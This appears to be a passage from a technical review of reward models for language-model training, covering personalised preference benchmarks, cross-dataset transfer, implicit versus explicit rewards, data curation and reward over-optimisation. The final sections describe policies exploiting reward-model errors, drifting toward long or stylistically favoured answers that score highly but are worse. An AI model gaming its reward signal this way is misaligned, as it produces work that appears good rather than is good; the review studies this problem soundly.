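The benefit varied widely between users. With 32 choices from one user, whose tastes conflicted with the model's defaults, accuracy rose from 31.3% to 76.4%. With 32 from another, it rose only from 53.0% to 60.5%. These simulated users are easier to learn about than real ones, because each user's choices all came from a short written profile. Real people often change their minds when they judge the same pair again, so 32 of their choices would probably reveal less.

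Much of the effect may come from the written description. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained small reward models to read a user's past comparisons directly, with each answer marked as chosen or rejected. They then swapped all the marks, so that the history described someone with the opposite tastes. Only 14% of the previously correct predictions changed.

The models did use the history. On one dataset, including the history raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on its training examples from 48% to 97%, but the model was only 53% accurate on new comparisons. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models used shortcuts, such as recognising which questions a user had asked before, instead of learning what the user liked.

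Their remedy adjusts some of the reward model's weights for each user. For every past comparison, it shifts the weights so that answers resembling the chosen one score higher and answers resembling the rejected one score lower. They prove, for a simplified one-layer case, that swapping the chosen and rejected marks exactly reverses this adjustment. With this method, swapping the marks changed predictions 78% of the time, and accuracy on new comparisons rose to between 61% and 75%, depending on the dataset and model. The 78% partly follows from the method's design, so the accuracy is stronger evidence. The users were simulated, and the models had at most about a billion parameters. Larger models may make better use of a user's history.

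### Four answers and four requests

The reward models in these experiments often received context in a form absent from their training data, which could explain some of their failures. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) avoids this problem by putting the context in the user's request, a kind of input that any reward model should have been trained on.

The test starts with 1,097 tasks in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each task, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each task also has four new requests, each describing a situation in which one of the answers fits best. For a question about armed robbery, one request comes from someone drafting legal documents who needs a precise definition, and the matching answer is short and formal. Another comes from someone preparing a safety workshop for teenagers, and the matching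 answer is long and chatty. Every request also has two paraphrases, to test whether the wording matters.

The best scores among 24 configurations were 69.97% on pairs and 49.27% at picking the best of four:

| | Pairs | Best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model | 69.97% | 49.16% |
| Qwen3-235B, asked to rank all four answers | 69.77% | 49.27% |
| Tulu 3 8B, explicit reward model | 62.68% | 39.26% |
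| Tulu 3 8B, trained with DPO | 55.38% | 31.07% |
| A model that always ranks the four answers the same way | 50% | 25% |

The last row follows from the design, since each answer is right for exactly one of the four requests. The best models are therefore well above chance but still pick the wrong answer about half the time. Size didn't help much. Qwen3-235B did no better overall than the Skywork model, though it is nearly thirty times as large.

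The two Tulu models share the same underlying language model, which makes them a useful comparison between an explicit reward model and the implicit one that DPO creates. The explicit model scored 7 points higher on pairs and 8 points higher on picking the best of four. Zephyr, the only other DPO-trained model in the test, scored 54.48% on pairs. The test included only two DPO models, but the result fits with other evidence that implicit reward models generalise less well beyond their training data.

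Zhou and Li also counted how often a model ranked all four answers identically for all three phrasings of a request. The Skywork model did so 58% of the time and Qwen3-235B only 16%. Qwen3-235B was given the answers in a different shuffled order each time, which may explain some of its inconsistency. A model could also score 100% by ignoring the request and always giving the same ranking. The DPO models were about as consistent as the Skywork model, at 56% and 59%, despite being much less accurate. They may have favored certain styles largely regardless of the request.

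Scores were lower on reasoning tasks than on chat. On pairs, the Skywork model scored 65.85% for reasoning and 73.10% for chat. Zhou and Li checked the mathematics and code for correctness, so the answers differed only in style, and a derivation leaves less room for stylistic differences. These differences may be harder to detect, but they may also matter less to users.

Language models wrote the requests and answers and did most of the checking. The researchers inspected a fifth of the tasks by hand. This can catch obvious mistakes, but it doesn't show how often people given one of the requests would pick the intended answer. If people picked it only 85% of the time, for example, some of the tested models' apparent errors would be reasonable choices. The benchmark also covers only style in English, and Zhou and Li did not test whether a higher score leads to a better assistant.

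### When the context is a person

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) took 2,830 questions from real users and criteria for what each user wanted from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the criteria and another designed to avoid them. No reward model scored above 76% in any of the three subject areas. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, scored between 72.4% and 75.9%.

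In the main test, Ma and colleagues gave the models neither the criteria nor the user's history, so the models could only judge which answer was better in general. Their scores therefore don't show a failure to use context. When Gemini 3 Flash received the criteria, it chose correctly 97.8% to 99.1% of the time. It had an advantage because it had written the answers from the same criteria, but most of the gap between these scores and those in the main test clearly came from missing information.

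Without the context, the models did better than chance because what one user wants often overlaps with what most people want. In one example, the user has a problem at work, and one of the criteria is communication with a supervisor. The preferred answer suggests planning a conversation with the supervisor, while the other goes into technical detail. Many readers would prefer the first without knowing anything about the user. The rejected answers were also slightly worse in general. Human raters gave them between 4.3 and 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.9 or more for the preferred ones. No second user prefers the rejected answer, so a model can use these differences to score above chance, which it could not do with the pizza pairs.

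When Ma and colleagues added up to ten of each user's earlier questions to the input, the reward models' accuracy fell. They then trained a separate model to turn this history into a list of the user's likely criteria. With the list, the reward models generally recovered the lost accuracy and often exceeded their original scores. This agrees with Pitis and colleagues' result that a written summary of past choices is useful, and with Wang and colleagues' finding that raw choices are hard to use.

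The benchmark was a weak guide to which reward model would produce the best answers. Ma and colleagues had six reward models each pick the best of 16 responses from a small Qwen model. The rank correlation between these results and the benchmark scores was 0.26, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. In a second trial, which used reinforcement learning, it was 0.37. The reward model with the lowest benchmark accuracy came second in both trials. These correlations are very uncertain because there were only six models, but two older personalised benchmarks did worse.

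### Choosing well and writing badly

The newest test of this kind, in *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), examines finished assistants. It gave eight current models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, a user's standing preference and a request, then changed only the situation. In one case, a user who likes painfully hot food asks what to order at a noodle place. The user is eating alone in the first situation and sharing a bowl in the second with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce. The model chooses from the same four replies each time. To pass, it must pick the reply that follows the preference in the first situation and a suitable reply that sets it aside in the second.

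Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.4% of the 1,227 pairs, GPT-6 Astra on 57.9% and Grok 4.6, the lowest, on 23.6%. Random choice would succeed on 12.5%. When Lu and colleagues removed the situation, the five models they tested stopped distinguishing between the two halves of a pair, which confirms that the situation had guided their choices. These situations also require the model to infer what they imply, unlike the one-line criteria in the pizza data.

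The models did much worse when they had to write their own replies. Both replies were suitable in only 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs, and in most of the rest the model followed the preference in both situations. The figures for choosing and writing replies are not directly comparable, because another language model graded the written replies and Lu and colleagues excluded those that hedged between two options. But the same pattern appeared on pairs where a model had already chosen correctly from the four replies. A reward model that uses context well may therefore not be enough, since a policy could recognise the right answer without writing it.

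Some of the failures are debatable. One user drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee and has just enough credit for the ordinary coffee in a self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the ordinary coffee when picking from four replies, but when writing its own, it advised skipping the urn and going to another shop later. The grader marked this advice wrong, although someone who drinks nothing else might welcome it. Two annotators agreed on 99.25% of their judgements about when a preference should apply, but they judged revised versions of 200 pairs, not the set Lu and colleagues used to test the models.

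When Lu and colleagues clarified the instruction by explaining that a preference can be true without applying to the current situation, GPT-6 Astra's success rate on written replies rose from 17.9% to 26.8%. The model still followed the preference in both situations in 54% of pairs.

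## Tests on other datasets and tasks, and the effect of broader training data

Developers often apply a reward model to prompts and answers unlike those it was trained on. The simplest way to measure how this affects preference accuracy is to train a reward model on one set of comparisons and test it on another. These tests don't train a policy, so over-optimisation can't lower the scores.

### From one dataset to another

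Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They mainly wanted to know whether a strong model can learn from labels produced by a weaker one, and weak labels cause errors of their own. But for comparison they also trained 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen reward models on the original labels, and these show the effect of changing the dataset by itself. On the helpfulness datasets, the Llama models had these accuracies:

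| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

Scores within a column can be compared fairly because they come from the same test set. On Anthropic Helpful, the model trained on HelpSteer3 chose correctly 61.0% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the model trained on Anthropic Helpful itself. Guessing scores 50%, so the HelpSteer3 model beat guessing by only about half as much. Comparing along a row can mislead because some datasets are easier than others. A Llama model trained on Anthropic Harmless scored 72.5% on its own test set but 92.6% on PKU-SafeRLHF, another harmlessness dataset.

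Across both model families and all 24 combinations of training set and unfamiliar test set, reward models scored an average of 5.2 points below a model trained on the test set's own data. The average loss was 8.4 points for helpfulness and only 2.0 for harmlessness. The harmlessness figure is low mainly because of an odd result on PKU-SafeRLHF, where models trained on either of the other two datasets beat the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself, in one case by 96.5% to 89.3%. On the other two harmlessness test sets, the average loss was 5.9 points.

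These datasets differ in many ways. Several annotators gave graded preferences for each HelpSteer3 pair, GPT-4 rated the UltraFeedback answers on several qualities, and Anthropic's labellers picked one of two answers. The preferred answers average 389 tokens (words or fragments of words) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. The preferred answer is the longer one in 56% to 59% of the helpfulness pairs but only 34% to 43% of the harmlessness pairs. The training sets range from about 8,000 to 115,000 pairs. Le and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say which difference causes the loss. Some of the loss may not be error, because if the people who labelled two datasets wanted different things, no single set of scores could satisfy both. Which dataset a pair came from would then be another piece of hidden context.

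Variety within a dataset doesn't guarantee transfer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes its comparisons as human-annotated and covering diverse tasks and languages, yet training on them gave the lowest score in the table. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) also found an advantage to training on matching data. Among reward models trained on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and an earlier Skywork dataset, the one trained on the same dataset as the test set usually did best.

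Le and colleagues propose a remedy called anchoring. Their idea is that training on one dataset can overwrite features that the language model had already learned and that would be useful elsewhere. They therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model and penalise the reward model for moving away from it:

$$\text{loss} = \text{preference loss} + \lambda \cdot \text{average}\,\big\| h - h_{\text{frozen}} \big\|^2$$

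Here $h$ is the hidden state, the list of numbers the model uses to represent each token of a response in its last layer. The penalty lengthened training by about 14%.

Le and colleagues tested anchoring on reward models trained with labels from a weaker model. Weak labels on their own added 1.15 points to the average loss on unfamiliar datasets, and anchoring cut this to 0.23. The 5.2 points that models lose even with the original labels remained. Nobody knows whether anchoring would reduce this larger loss, because they didn't test it on models trained with the original labels.

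The results also varied a great deal. Anchoring raised a Llama model's accuracy from 54.4% to 61.2% when the model was trained on weakly labelled HelpSteer3 pairs and tested on Anthropic Helpful. On the same pair of datasets, it lowered a Qwen model's accuracy from 59.4% to 56.8%, below that of the small model that had supplied the labels. Stronger penalties lowered the Qwen model's accuracy further, as did anchoring the middle layers. Preserving what a language model has already learned can't help much if the preferences in the two datasets are based on different criteria.

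### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues, who also analyzed cyclic preferences, give a theory of when a reward model will rank new answers correctly, based on two properties they call margin and connectivity.

The margin is the gap between the true scores of two answers. A reward model ranks a pair correctly whenever its error in estimating the margin is smaller than the margin. If one answer truly scores 2 points above the other, an error of 1.5 leaves the ranking correct. If it scores 1 point above, the same error can reverse the order.

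Connectivity is about whether the training pairs can tell apart the scoring rules that matter on the test. Suppose that a reward model scores answers on correctness and politeness, and that the two answers in every training pair are equally polite. A rule that rewards politeness and a rule that punishes it then make the same predictions for every training pair, so no amount of such data can show which is right. If the test includes polite and rude answers, the model may rank them either way. Pukdee and colleagues define connectivity as

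$$\lambda = \min_{f,\,g}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta_f - \Delta_g)^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var}_{\text{test}}(f-g)}$$

where $f$ and $g$ are any two scoring rules that the reward model could learn, and $\Delta_f$ is the gap that $f$ puts between the two answers in a pair. The top of the fraction measures how much the two rules disagree about the training pairs, and the bottom measures how much they disagree about the test answers. In the example, the top is zero and so is the connectivity.

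They then prove a lower limit on accuracy. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and the reward model is able to represent the true scores, then with high probability, for any gap $k$,

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \Pr\big(|\Delta^*| \ge k\big) - \frac{D\,C}{k^2\,\lambda}$$

where $\Delta^*$ is the true gap between two test answers, $D$ is a constant, and $C$ is larger for more flexible reward models and smaller for larger datasets. The first term is the share of test pairs with a wide enough gap, and the second is a penalty for poor estimates. $C$ typically shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so a dataset with half the connectivity needs about four times as many comparisons to get the same guarantee.

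In simulations with 16 items, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Connectivity was low when the rejected answers were nearly always very bad or nearly always very good. Choosing rejected answers to increase connectivity improved accuracy only when the margins were already large.

Pukdee and colleagues also tried the theory on real data. They took a frozen Llama model, trained a simple scoring layer on top of it with 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, and tested all four versions on UltraFeedback prompts:

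| Trained on | Margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP (Reddit votes) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margins but the best connectivity, and it prepared the model for UltraFeedback better than the two datasets with many safety questions. UltraFeedback did best by combining large margins with fairly good connectivity. However, PKU-SafeRLHF scored slightly higher than HH-RLHF despite smaller margins and worse connectivity, and four datasets are too few to give much support to a theory with two factors. The margins in the table are those the reward models learned, because the true margins are unknown. The test labels came from another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, so "accuracy" here means agreement with that model.

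A developer could still use connectivity as a check before paying for labels, because calculating it requires only the pairs of answers and a sample of the intended test. Margin is harder to plan for because it depends on the scores, which the developer needs the labels to learn.

### Why DPO's implicit scores transfer differently

The form of the reward model also affects how well it transfers. A reward model can be implicit, as in DPO, or explicit, with its own scoring layer. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made an early systematic comparison of the two in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained both kinds on UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena votes in turn, and tested each on five other datasets.

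On new pairs from the training dataset, explicit and implicit models did about equally well, with explicit models winning 52% of the comparisons. On other datasets, explicit models won over 90%, and the accuracy of implicit models dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most. Lin and colleagues also changed the prompts and the answers separately. Implicit models did worse when the prompts changed from Reddit posts to news articles, and also when the prompts stayed the same but a newer model wrote the answers.

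*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them. This rules out one popular explanation for its poor performance, that it has a harder task to learn because it is also the policy and must do both. The implicit reward depends on how much training has changed an answer's probability, so a correct answer can score well even if it has only gone from extremely unlikely to slightly less unlikely. Razin, Lin and colleagues trained a small implicit reward model to recognise routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. It recognised 99.3% of them in new networks, slightly more than an explicit model did, but couldn't produce any.

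Razin and colleagues trace the problem to the way the two kinds of model learn from a pair. Suppose that the preferred answer is "Yes" and the rejected one is "No", and that the model later meets the answer "Sure". An explicit model computes its score from the hidden state of the whole answer. If only the scoring layer changes, one step of training changes the score of a new answer by an amount proportional to

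$$\big\langle h_{\text{new}},\; h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}} \big\rangle$$

This is positive when the new answer's hidden state is more like the chosen answer's than the rejected answer's. Language models tend to represent "Yes" and "Sure" similarly, so the score of "Sure" goes up too.

Training an implicit model, by contrast, has to make "Yes" more likely. Because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, this takes probability away from other tokens, and a close synonym in the same position is among the likeliest to lose it. In the formula for the implicit score, each match between hidden states has a coefficient that is positive when the two tokens are identical and can be negative when they differ. Training can therefore lower the score of an answer that means the same as the preferred one.

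Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for one-token answers, again with the hidden states fixed. The implicit model stays at exactly 50% accuracy on tokens not seen in training, while an explicit model can do much better if the hidden states are well organised.

In an experiment with longer answers, the researchers wrote four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of model learned the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, far below chance. When the wording changed, the implicit models almost always preferred the answers that disagreed.

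Ordinary datasets contain much more varied wording, so the effect is smaller there. Razin and colleagues trained six language models of between 1 and 8 billion parameters on general chat (UltraFeedback) and then on mathematics (RewardMATH):

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
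| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit models were better when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same, while implicit models were equal or better when the subject changed. In the last row, though, both kinds were only about as good as guessing, so the evidence favoring implicit models comes from the third row, where they led by nearly 10 points. Razin and colleagues leave open the reason for that lead.

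Razin and colleagues' results mostly agree with those of Lin and colleagues, who tested on other chat and summarisation datasets. Those datasets changed the wording more than the kind of task. The two studies disagree about new pairs from the training dataset, where Lin and colleagues found no difference and Razin and colleagues found one of more than 10 points on chat. The studies used different models and training settings. A developer thinking of using a DPO-trained policy to score new answers would do well to measure the gap directly.

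### More data and better labels

If a reward model does poorly on unfamiliar comparisons, a developer can try training it on a broader range of data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and used 26 million of them to train eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and changed only the data.

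The researchers spent most of their effort deciding which labels to trust. In the first stage, people carefully checked a small set of pairs, using search engines to verify factual claims and running code. A group of language models then labelled many more pairs, guided by similar human-checked examples. The researchers trained a reward model on the results, found the human-checked pairs it got wrong, and collected similar pairs to label. They ran this cycle eight times and accumulated about a million pairs. In the second stage, which was automated, they kept public pairs whose labels agreed with both a reward model trained only on human-checked data and either the best current reward model or the language models.

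The best regular model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model in the comparison had 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8%. The improvement was especially large on RM-Bench's hard questions, where the worse answer has the more attractive style. The new model scored 86.5% on these questions, and the older one scored 54.0%.

In a trial with an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the small dataset the researchers started with. With curated data, however, accuracy kept rising as the dataset grew, and about 290,000 pairs were enough to beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model. Reversing the labels of some discarded pairs and putting them back also helped, which suggests that many public labels are wrong, at least by the standard of the people who checked them.

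Liu and colleagues also varied how people labelled the data. These trials covered one round of the first stage, starting from a reward model with an average score of 71.0:

| What human annotators had | Average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidance for that pair | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, code execution and other AI models | 74.2 |

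Filtering the data with language models alone improved results by 0.1 points. The annotators in the first row worked much as labellers usually do, and their labels improved results by only slightly more. The guidance in the second row describes what a good answer to each prompt would need, so it supplies some of the context that ordinary labellers have to guess. The final reward model still receives only the conversation and an answer, so it can use only as much of this context as it can infer from the prompt.

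The tools in the third row brought the largest gain, and they mainly help people check whether an answer is correct. So it is unclear how much of the improvement concerns facts and how much concerns taste.

### Factual and subjective tests

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this question most directly in *WorldPM*. They trained reward models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, treating the answer with more net votes as preferred. They measured how the loss on three kinds of test changed as the training data grew.

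All three models kept improving with more data on tests with planted flaws, such as a factual error or a well-written answer that misses the question. On objective tests in mathematics, code, knowledge and following instructions, the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all of them, the 7-billion-parameter model improved on some and got worse on others, and the smallest improved on none. On subjective tests, where the labels came from Chatbot Arena users, trained annotators or GPT-4, more data did not help any of the models. Their losses soon levelled off, and some began to rise.

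Wang and colleagues suspect that the models' style preferences conflict with those behind the test labels. Early in training, the models relied heavily on length. They chose correctly 82% of the time when voters had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% when voters had preferred the shorter one. With more data, accuracy rose steadily on the pairs where the shorter answer won and held up on the others, so the models were learning to rely less on length. Many Chatbot Arena users and GPT-4 favor long answers, so a model with less of this bias can score worse on their labels. When the researchers corrected for length and formatting, the largest model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most subjective tests. But more training data still didn't help, so style can't be the whole explanation.

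Broad data also served as preparation for a smaller dataset. The researchers fine-tuned their models on three other preference datasets and compared them with models that had skipped the StackExchange stage. These are the average gains for the 72-billion-parameter model, in percentage points:

| Fine-tuning dataset | Pairs | Gain on eight objective tests | Gain on three subjective tests |
|---|---|---|---|
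| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The extra stage helped most when the later dataset was small, and it mostly improved factual judgement. Gains on the three subjective tests were modest, though scores on one of them were already near 98%, which left little room for improvement.

The Skywork results are more encouraging for subjective tasks. On a benchmark of Chatbot Arena votes, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 77.3%, compared with 64.2% for the earlier 70-billion-parameter model. The gain was larger on a companion benchmark of questions with right answers, where the scores were 83.4% and 64.4%. Liu and colleagues drew on dozens of collections of judgements of AI answers, while the StackExchange votes came from people answering each other's mostly technical questions. The Skywork data were therefore more likely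 to contain comparisons like those in the test.

Models also have less to gain on subjective tests. If two Chatbot Arena users agreed 65% of the time, which Pitis and colleagues give as the low end for such choices, the best attainable accuracy would be between 65% and 77%. A model that scored 77.3% could then improve only by learning which individuals had voted. If users agree more often, it still has some room to improve. A flat line on a subjective test can therefore mean that the model has stopped learning or that it has already learned everything the labels have in common.

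Wang and colleagues trained one model only on preference pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board. It agreed with 62.9% of Chatbot Arena votes, about the same as a model trained on the whole site (62.8%) and better than one trained on Reddit (55.1%), although Reddit covers far more topics. This result, like the success of SHP in Pukdee and colleagues' experiment, suggests that the number of subjects in a dataset poorly predicts how well it will transfer.

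Another approach is to change what the reward model predicts. ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, scores several qualities of an answer and combines the scores with weights that depend on the prompt. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it averaged 67.4% on the seven benchmarks, compared with 69.1% for an earlier Skywork model of the same size that gives a single score. ArmoRM did better on the hard questions of RM-Bench, scoring 55.8% against 49.3%, so scoring qualities separately may make a reward model somewhat less likely to favor an answer for its style. But the two models were trained on different data, so this is weak evidence either way. Liu and colleagues also tested several versions of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma reward model with modified training losses, and none had a higher average than the original.

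Broader training data has not solved the problem of context either, since Skywork-Reward-V2 still picked the wrong answer about half the time in Zhou and Li's test.

### First on one test and last on another

The best of the regular Skywork-Reward-V2 models scored 84.1% on RewardBench 2, ranking first among the models that Malik and colleagues tested. But it ranked last of ten in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026).

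Luo and colleagues wanted to find mistakes that a fixed benchmark would miss. They took 1,000 prompts from six public benchmarks, after rewriting the prompts in case the reward models had seen them, and collected five answers to each from a pool of 20 language models. Ten reward models scored all the answers. For every two reward models, the researchers selected the ten pairs of answers on which the two disagreed most, which gave 450 pairs in all. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged which answer was better. The agreement rate is the share of a reward model's disputed pairs on which it sided with the judge. For the eight models whose RewardBench 2 scores Liu and colleagues also report, the results were:

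| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Agreement on disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 75.8% | 91.6% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7% | 74.8% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.9% | 49.9% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 66.5% | 48.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1% | 44.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.2% | 37.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7% | 26.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 24.9% |

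A small reward model from 2023 also beat the last two, with 36.7%.

The Skywork model's agreement rate of 24.9% means that when it disagreed sharply with another reward model, the judge backed the other model about three times out of four. Guessing would score 50%, but the lower rate doesn't measure how often such disagreements occur. Because the judge must side with one model and against the other on each of these pairs, the ten agreement rates would average about 50% even if all ten models were excellent on ordinary pairs. The actual average is 49.9%. When Luo and colleagues chose pairs at random instead, the ranking changed considerably from run to run, as it would if the models were hard to tell apart on ordinary pairs.

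The way the test measures disagreement also matters. The researchers rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, then looked for pairs of answers where the gap between the two scores differed most from one model to the other. Suppose one model scores two answers 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.50 and 0.51. The gaps differ by 0.81, so the test selects this pair over one where the models prefer opposite answers by 0.3 each, a difference of only 0.6. The second model then counts as preferring the second answer, although it scored the two almost equally. A few extreme scores can squeeze the rest of a model's scores into a narrow band, and such a model could lose many disagreements even if none of its strong preferences were wrong.

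The choice of judge seems to have mattered less. On 200 of the disputed pairs, Claude agreed with two other language models at least 95% of the time, and with the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time. The rankings were also stable across five runs with different prompts and answers.

It may still partly reflect taste. Luo and colleagues describe a dispute over what happens if one lemming jumps off a cliff. Both answers correctly explain that mass suicide by lemmings is a myth from a 1958 Disney film. A Skywork model scored the shorter answer higher, while the judge preferred the fuller one. Luo and colleagues identify this as one of several recurring faults. On RM-Bench's hard questions, where the attractive answer is the wrong one, the Skywork model that came last in the disputes scored 86.5%, while an updated version of the model that came first scored 42.1%. Training may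 have taught the newer Skywork model to give less credit for length and polish, which could have made it lose disputes in which both answers were correct and the judge preferred the richer one. Nobody has tested this by sorting the disputed pairs into matters of fact and matters of style.

The discrepancy test is therefore poor evidence that the Skywork model is inaccurate in general, but better evidence that a score of 84.1% on a fixed benchmark doesn't carry over to the pairs on which good reward models disagree most. Those pairs can matter disproportionately, because anyone who uses a reward model to choose among many answers will pick the ones with extreme scores.

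Disputed pairs labelled by the judge may also be useful for training. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned an ArmoRM-based reward model on 4,500 such pairs, and its overall score on RewardBench 2 rose from 56.8% to 59.9%. The model gained 4.5 points on mathematics but lost 5.4 on staying focused on the question and 1.6 on safety.

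## Experiments in training against a fixed set of comparisons

Benchmarks test a reward model on preselected answers. In training, the policy writes the answers, and every update makes high-scoring ones more common, including those that score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. Suppose labellers compared summaries of 20 to 50 words and usually preferred the fuller one. A reward model could learn that longer is better, which is true within that range. A policy trained on its scores might then drift towards 200-word summaries. No labeller ever saw summaries that long, so the reward model has to extrapolate, and it will probably score them higher still.

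### The over-optimisation curve

To measure this problem, researchers need to know the real quality of thousands of answers at every stage of training, and asking people would be slow and expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, introduced a substitute that most later experiments copy. A large "gold" reward model replaces the human judges and labels pairs of responses. The researchers train smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, optimise a policy against a proxy, and check the results with the gold model.

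The proxy's score keeps rising, while the gold score rises and then falls. For reinforcement learning, the gold score follows the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data behind it. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. It returns to zero, the starting model's score, at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. Beyond that point, training has made the policy worse than it was at the start.

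Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given distance but did not measurably improve the gold score. In their setup, stopping training earlier would have done about as well. Larger policies gave better answers overall but over-optimised about as much as smaller ones and peaked at a similar distance. Best-of-N sampling also over-optimised, at a smaller KL divergence than reinforcement learning.

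DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reported that DPO and similar methods over-optimise too. With GPT-4 judging quality, the same curve as in earlier work fitted win rates with half the error of a simple quadratic. Adding a length penalty did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a new law that includes the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. Such a law could help a developer decide how far to optimise with the data available, though a gold reward model only stands in for people.

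### How coverage limits the error

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, separate two sources of error: mistakes on the kind of response in the training data, and a policy that produces other kinds. They assume that every response has a true quality between 0 and 1. Let $L$ be the reward model's mean squared error on the distribution of prompts and responses it learned from. They prove that its estimate of a policy's average quality is wrong by at most $C\sqrt{L}$, where

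$$C = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\left[\left(\frac{p_{\text{policy}}(x,y)}{p_{\text{train}}(x,y)}\right)^{2}\right]}$$

The coefficient $C$ measures coverage. It equals 1 if the policy's responses have the same distribution as the training data, and it grows as the policy favours responses that are rare in that data.

For example, suppose that 99% of the responses in the training data are plain paragraphs and 1% are tables, and that the trained policy writes tables 90% of the time. Then

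$$C = \sqrt{\frac{0.1^2}{0.99} + \frac{0.9^2}{0.01}} \approx 9$$

A typical error of 0.05 on the training data could become an error of 0.45 on the policy's responses if the reward model judged paragraphs perfectly but overrated every table by 0.5. Tables are so rare in the training data that this mistake causes only a small error there. If they made up 10% of the data, $C$ would be 2.8, and a training error of 0.05 could become at most 0.14 on the policy's responses.

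Collecting more comparisons from the same source can reduce $L$ but leaves $C$ unchanged. A shift in prompts can increase $C$ further, up to the product of the coefficients for prompts and responses. If the policy produces a kind of response that is absent from the training data, the bound gives no guarantee.

The bound describes the worst case, and a reward model that generalises well could do much better. Developers can't calculate the bound from comparisons alone, because $L$ depends on the true quality of each response.

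### Refitting the reward model without new labels

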